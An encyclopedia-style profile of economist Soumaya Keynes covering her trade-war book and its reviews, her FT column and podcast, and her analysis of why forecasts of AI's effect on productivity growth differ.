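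Keynes's most distinctive advice, drawn from China's experience, is that a government needs at least one thing it could withhold if another country tried to bully it. She concludes that it can't find every weak point in its supply chains, partly because companies may not know their suppliers' suppliers or may not want to reveal them. In Trump's first term China answered tariffs with tariffs, which had limited force because it bought much less from America than it sold. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons.

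This advice suits large economies best, since a small country may control nothing that others can't buy elsewhere. Leverage also weakens when a country uses it. Keynes herself says the United States is working hard to escape its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

### Who failed to coordinate?

In 2019 Keynes asked why Washington didn't bring its allies together, but in 2026 she put part of the blame on the allies. The book compares the United States to a pirate ship, China to a warship and the EU to a slow merchant ship with no guns. She told EconoFact that nobody apart from the United States and China wants to take sides. Britain, for instance, wants cheap Chinese goods but relies on the United States for its nuclear deterrent. She suggested turning some of the criticism of Trump "back on all those other boats".

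That is close to what Vaughn had told her about the EU, and it was not entirely new to her. The 2020 article had observed that when subsidies harm many countries at once, each government has a reason to let another bring the case.

But she is still not persuaded by Vaughn's strategy. She told The Wire China that a big WTO case might have achieved something if a group of large countries had brought it early enough. On The Daily Show in May 2026, she said Trump should have worked with allies, because Europe now had to deal with American tariffs as well as Chinese exports. Vaughn's approach also failed to achieve its own goals. The United States gave China a list of demands about subsidies and China, in Keynes's words, "shredded it". She now thinks the Trump administration is probably right to stop trying to change China's economic model.

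Her bigger change of mind is about common trade rules. During Trump's first term, officials from the United States, the EU and Japan discussed common limits on subsidies. Some hoped that China would sign up to them in return for lower American tariffs. Keynes told Krugman that she and Bown were then the loudest voices telling Trump to use the rule book. She no longer believes that everyone will agree to new common rules, and expects a grand bargain only after decades, perhaps once trade barriers have become much worse. Bown would like to be more hopeful about cooperation but concedes that she is probably right.

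### The argument over Chinese cars

Keynes and Bown argued most heatedly over internet-connected cars. The United States effectively bans imports of these cars from China if they contain Chinese software or hardware. Bown supports a ban where no technical fix exists. He imagines someone remotely stopping a city's cars and buses in the middle of winter, so that ambulances and fire engines can't get through.

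Keynes accepted there was a risk but doubted that a complete ban was proportionate. Hackers might attack other cars too, and many smartphones come from China, so she wondered where the bans would stop. She preferred a technical test of what information a car could send back. She was uneasy that security officials often call something frightening without showing much evidence, and noted that other countries had not imposed similar bans.

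She has softened her position since finishing the book. After further conversations, she told EconoFact that the danger of a remote "kill switch" was real and that a ban was not completely unreasonable in some cases. Her preferred test has a weakness here, because a manufacturer can change a car's software over the internet after the car has passed. Phones receive updates in the same way, so her point about consistency still holds.

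### Reviews and endorsements

The reviewer for the free-market magazine Reason liked the book's jokes and found the chapter on China's broken price signals the most compelling. Chinese officials keep failing businesses alive, so overproduction does not drive out the weakest producers as it normally would. But the reviewer, in *How To Win a Trade War?*, thought Keynes and Bown worked too hard at balance and wanted a sharper account of how government intervention hurts the people it is supposed to help. Elizabeth Van Heuvelen, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, saw that balance as a strength. In the IMF's magazine, F&D (2026), she praised the book as an honest account of the trade-offs, though not a playbook for victory.

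Reason has a point about the title, since a reader who wants instructions will often get a list of risks. But the book would need stronger evidence to give firmer verdicts, and Keynes describes the evidence on whether industrial policy can revive manufacturing as very murky. Keynes and Bown also take sides on some practical questions. Keynes, for example, recommends wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who lose their jobs to trade and take worse-paid ones, and says there is evidence that it can pay for itself.

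Reed (2026), an intelligence analyst, made the most searching criticism in *The Geopolitical Reading List*. He admired the book's broad definition of a trade war but said Keynes and Bown treated hidden dependence mainly as a shortage of data. He wanted to know who in a government or company has the job of spotting economic coercion and warning others. He also thought that calling multinationals "soldiers" made them sound too obedient, because large firms lobby for and against tariffs and pursue their own aims. The second criticism is only partly fair. Bown readily agreed when the Daily Show host Jon Stewart called the companies mercenaries, and he and Keynes have described how American steelmakers lobbied for tariffs while aluminium companies opposed them. The gap Reed identifies is real, though he has a professional interest in it because his company sells tools for managing geopolitical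 risk.

The quotations on British publisher Pan Macmillan's page for *How to Win a Trade War* (2026) are weaker evidence of the book's quality. The publisher chose the Observer and TLS extracts from press coverage. The rest are endorsements from other writers, including Krugman, who was a guest on Trade Talks in March 2025, and Tim Harford, a fellow FT columnist.

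## The Financial Times column and The Economics Show

The FT announced in May 2023 that it had hired Keynes, then Britain economics editor at The Economist, and she started that July. Roush (2023), in *Financial Times hires Keynes as podcast host and columnist*, reported that she would write about "the new ideas, old arguments and current debates over the economy" and host a weekly economics podcast from 2024.

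The weekly column carries her name, so readers can attribute its arguments to her, which they could rarely do with her work at The Economist. It is similar in form to Free Exchange, and she uses it to explain why economists disagree.

Keynes also posts about economics on Bluesky. In October 2025 she shared figures there showing why importers paid lower tariffs than the headline rates. About 94% of American goods imports from China faced duties, but only 10% of those from Canada did, because of exemptions. On the same day she jokingly cursed researchers who put all their charts at the end of a paper.

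### The Economics Show

The podcast began on 20 May 2024. Keynes's first guest was Jason Furman, a former economic adviser to Barack Obama, and the question was whether the United States had finally borrowed too much. (The launch announcement called Furman a former director of the National Economic Council, but he ran the Council of Economic Advisers, a different White House body.)

In most episodes, Keynes spends about half an hour on one question with an outside expert or an FT colleague. According to InPublishing, the guests the FT had planned for the first months included Emily Oster on the economics of parenting, Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Federal Reserve on interest rates, and the Nobel prizewinner Angus Deaton on what is wrong with economics. The show covers a much wider range of topics than Trade Talks, and listeners need less background.

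A July 2026 episode of the Financial Times' *The Economics Show with Soumaya Keynes* covered weight-loss drugs. Richer people in Western countries, especially women, tend to be thinner, perhaps because money makes people thin or because being thin helps them earn more. Keynes interviewed Rebecca Diamond, a Harvard professor whose working paper, according to the show, found that women who used the new drugs were more likely to find jobs and partners. Keynes then spoke to Claer Barrett, the FT's consumer editor, who takes one of the drugs. Diamond's finding suggests that weight affects women's prospects, but the evidence is weaker if the users already differed from other women in income or ambition.

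Trade and economic coercion took up much of the show in 2026, the year *How to Win a Trade War* came out. In February Keynes discussed the new tariffs that Trump announced after the Supreme Court ruled his earlier ones illegal. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage for Gulf oil, she interviewed Edward Fishman, who wrote a book on economic chokepoints. A week later, the historian Mark Harrison joined her to discuss whether blockades, embargoes and sanctions work. Other episodes from that period covered falling birth rates, the failures of "nudge" theory and what an economist eats for lunch.

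In July she asked Tyler Goodspeed, who had written a book on why economies shrink, why the war had not caused a recession. Several economists had warned that a long closure of the strait could cause one, and oil had risen to almost twice its pre-war price. They discussed why the world economy had become more resistant to recessions, and whether horoscopes might predict them better than forecasters do.

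A directory entry for the Financial Times' *The Economics Show with Soumaya Keynes* listed 119 episodes by May 2026, 62 of them from 2025. The total appears to include trailers and episodes of other FT podcasts. Keynes's colleagues presented much of the show between late November 2025 and her return on 30 January 2026. Over four of those weeks, Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, hosted a series of conversations with Paul Krugman. In September 2026 Keynes was still hosting the show weekly, by then usually on Fridays instead of Mondays.

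### Why forecasts of AI's effect differ

Keynes's most detailed writing on AI is the Financial Times column *How to get big numbers when predicting AI’s effect on growth*, which MIT dates to 10 May 2024, ten days before the podcast began. She compared three estimates of how much generative AI would add to annual productivity growth. Goldman Sachs expected about 1.5 percentage points in rich countries over a decade. The consultancy McKinsey expected between 0.1 and 0.6 points from 2023 to 2040. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected at most 0.2 points over the next ten years.

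She opened by admitting to "tuning out much of the debate" over whether AI will destroy humanity, and joked about ending up as a paper clip, a reference to a thought experiment in which a powerful AI told to make paper clips turns everything else into them. Keynes does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or on how governments should regulate AI, although she supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

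In his paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimates the productivity gain from AI as roughly the share of the economy's tasks that it affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Keynes reported his inputs as about 5% of tasks and a saving of about 15%.

If an economy spends £100 on all its work and AI makes £5 worth of that work 15% cheaper, the economy saves 75p. It can then produce the same things for £99.25, so productivity rises by about 0.75%. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Keynes's figure of 0.2 is higher, probably because it also allows for the extra investment that AI would encourage.

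The 5% is the product of two numbers. Price of Thinking, a website that explains the economics of AI, says Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could affect roughly a fifth of American work tasks. He then assumed that companies could profitably automate only about a quarter of those in the near future. So most of his caution is about cost and timing, because even when AI can do a task, setting up the system can cost a company more than it saves.

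Changing the inputs changes the forecast a great deal. Only the first row below uses Acemoglu's numbers, and the others are illustrations.

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 15% | 0.75% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 0.3 |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 1.5 |

If companies automated all of Acemoglu's original fifth of tasks, his estimate would quadruple. Doubling his assumed 15% saving as well gives the top of McKinsey's range, and a forecast as large as Goldman's would require AI to save 40% on two-fifths of all work. Acemoglu also thought 15% might be too high, because AI might struggle with harder tasks, where a decision depends on a lot of context or nobody can measure success objectively. Keynes jokingly suggested column writing as an example.

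How quickly a gain arrives matters as much as its size. If the 6% gain in the third row takes twenty years instead of ten, it adds only 0.3 points a year. McKinsey drew on evidence that use of a new technology can take up to 27 years after its commercial launch to level off. Goldman's analysts based their forecast on the electric motor and the personal computer, each of which led to a productivity boom of about 1.5 points a year in the United States. But those booms took twenty years to start. Keynes pointed out that Goldman was predicting a boom over "a decade", not necessarily the one that had just begun. The analysts expected most of the benefit after 2030, and cited surveys in which fewer than one company in twenty regularly used generative AI in production.

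The column's most useful point is that Goldman and Acemoglu were forecasting different periods. A reader who saw only the headline figures would think they disagreed by a factor of seven or more about the same ten years. Some of that gap comes from the difference in periods, and some from a real disagreement about how much work AI can do.

### New products and new ideas

Acemoglu's multiplication includes only savings on work people already do. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, criticised him for leaving out the possibility that AI would perform new tasks or create new products. Acemoglu replied that the industry was concentrating on other things, such as digital advertising.

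Keynes thought this question of scope might be bigger than those of speed and scale, because AI could help with research. Countries have put more resources into innovation for smaller returns, and she cited a 2020 study that found US research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. If AI helped scientists find ideas faster, the economy could keep growing more quickly for years, whereas a cheaper way of doing an existing task gives a one-time gain. Ben Jones of Northwestern University told her the effect could exceed even the most optimistic automation forecasts. Keynes did not estimate the effect or say which forecast she believed.

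Other researchers have since produced much larger figures. In October 2025 her fellow FT columnist Tim Harford contrasted Acemoglu with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The Financial Times' *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* gives Acemoglu's estimate as about 0.1 percentage points a year, and Epoch's as growth of more than 20% a year once certain conditions hold. At 20% a year, an economy grows to about six times its size in a decade.

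No choice of inputs in Acemoglu's formula gives a result like that. Even if AI made 30% of all tasks free, the formula would give a gain of roughly 30% in total, or under 3% a year for ten years. Epoch AI found that growth might pass 20% a year with the same 30% of tasks automated, because AI systems in its model act as additional workers, and the extra output pays for more of them, which raises output further.

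The result depends heavily on how much one task delays another. If AI can design a bridge in a minute but a crew still needs two years to build it, faster design barely increases the number of bridges built. Epoch's researchers acknowledge that stronger bottlenecks would delay the acceleration. Their figure shows what could happen under particular assumptions, and it is much less certain than a simple percentage makes it look.

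### The Acemoglu interview

Acemoglu came on The Economics Show on 2 September 2024, a few weeks before he won the Nobel prize. The Financial Times' *Rethinking the AI boom, with Daron Acemoğlu* (2024) describes a conversation about AI, productivity growth and what the technology would mean for workers and the middle class. Keynes had ended her May column by mentioning how people would share the proceeds of growth, a subject she left open then and took up in the interview.

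On the show, Acemoglu said that AI could help workers communicate better and control their own data, and could open up opportunities for people in poor or remote places, given the right policies. According to MIT News, he wanted a public debate about a "technically feasible and socially beneficial different direction of technology". He thinks companies are developing AI for the wrong purposes, and his low forecast partly reflects his expectation that they will continue to do so.

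Acemoglu made much the same case in a February 2026 interview listed by MIT Learn (2026). He called for AI that creates new tasks for people instead of replacing them, and warned that current incentives favour automation and centralisation. Keynes has not said that she shares his opinions.

### Evidence since 2024

Acemoglu's inputs date from early 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. For one kind of work, the savings may now be much larger. Furman, Keynes's first podcast guest, estimated in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of 35. That would cut staff by about 70%, compared with Acemoglu's average cost saving of 15%.

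Furman claimed only that AI could reproduce the past work of the council, a small office of economists that is hardly typical of the whole economy. He thought whether AI should replace the staff was a separate and more important question, partly because young economists learn by doing that work. Many of his friends and former colleagues disliked even the narrower claim.

The effect on the whole economy is harder to find. EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), a July interview with Jed Kolko of PIIE, reports that AI has visibly affected share prices, investment and electricity demand, but not yet employment to any great extent.

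The investment is weak evidence for or against Acemoglu's forecast, which estimated the savings from using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later gets useful work out of it. The small effect on employment is also weaker evidence against a productivity boom than it may seem, since a company can use AI to produce more with the same staff.

Keynes returned to the question on her show in March 2026, when she spoke to John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor, who write an FT newsletter on AI and work. In its episode notes, the FT dismissed some claims about AI as exaggerated but referred to "unmistakable signs that AI is boosting productivity". That may not be Keynes's own conclusion.

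### Inflation, chips and borrowing

In May 2026 Keynes interviewed Austan Goolsbee, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, about whether AI could help reduce inflation. The theory is that AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, so prices rise more slowly and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates. They discussed how anyone would know this was happening, and what would follow if AI's advocates were wrong. If a central bank cuts rates because it expects a productivity boom, and the boom doesn't come, the cuts will make inflation worse.

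Her September episodes were about the costs of building AI, which come sooner than the benefits. On 4 September her guest was Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of the semiconductor analysis firm TechInsights and former chief economist of the American government's chip subsidy office. Data centres use huge numbers of memory chips, and prices had shot up as American technology companies locked in massive orders, according to *The Economics Show*. Phones and laptops need memory chips too, so in the short run AI was making consumer electronics more expensive, although its advocates promise lower prices.

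A week later Keynes asked Ruchir Sharma, chair of Rockefeller International and a contributing editor at the FT, whether America's government debt could burst the AI bubble. Technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres, and the government was also borrowing vast sums. Sharma argued that the two worries were more closely connected than they appeared, because rising yields on government bonds could make borrowing more expensive for AI companies.

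Suppose the government pays investors 4% and a technology company, a slightly riskier borrower, pays 5%. If the government then has to offer 5%, investors will probably want about 6% from the company. On $100 billion of new borrowing, that costs the company an extra $1 billion a year. A data centre that was barely worth building at the old rate may no longer be worth it. The danger is greatest for companies that need to keep borrowing, because a rise in rates doesn't affect the fixed-rate loans they already have.

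### AI and Britain

On 26 June 2026 Keynes spoke to Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, about how countries other than the United States and China can secure access to AI. The American government had used export restrictions to stop foreigners from using the newest models from Anthropic, a leading American AI company. In its notes for the episode, the FT asked what leverage other countries had and whether they could use AI to boost their economies.

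*How to Win a Trade War* deals with the same problem in other industries, but here Britain's supplier was an ally. The restriction on Anthropic showed that Washington could also use measures like its limits on chip exports to China against friendly countries.

Keynes said in 2026 that AI could reduce demand for Britain's services exports. For example, a foreign company that now pays a London firm for legal drafting or market research might use an AI system instead. Acemoglu's formula counts the company's saving as a productivity gain but doesn't show which country benefits. British companies could make similar savings on their own work, so the overall effect on Britain would depend on whether those savings outweighed the lost exports.
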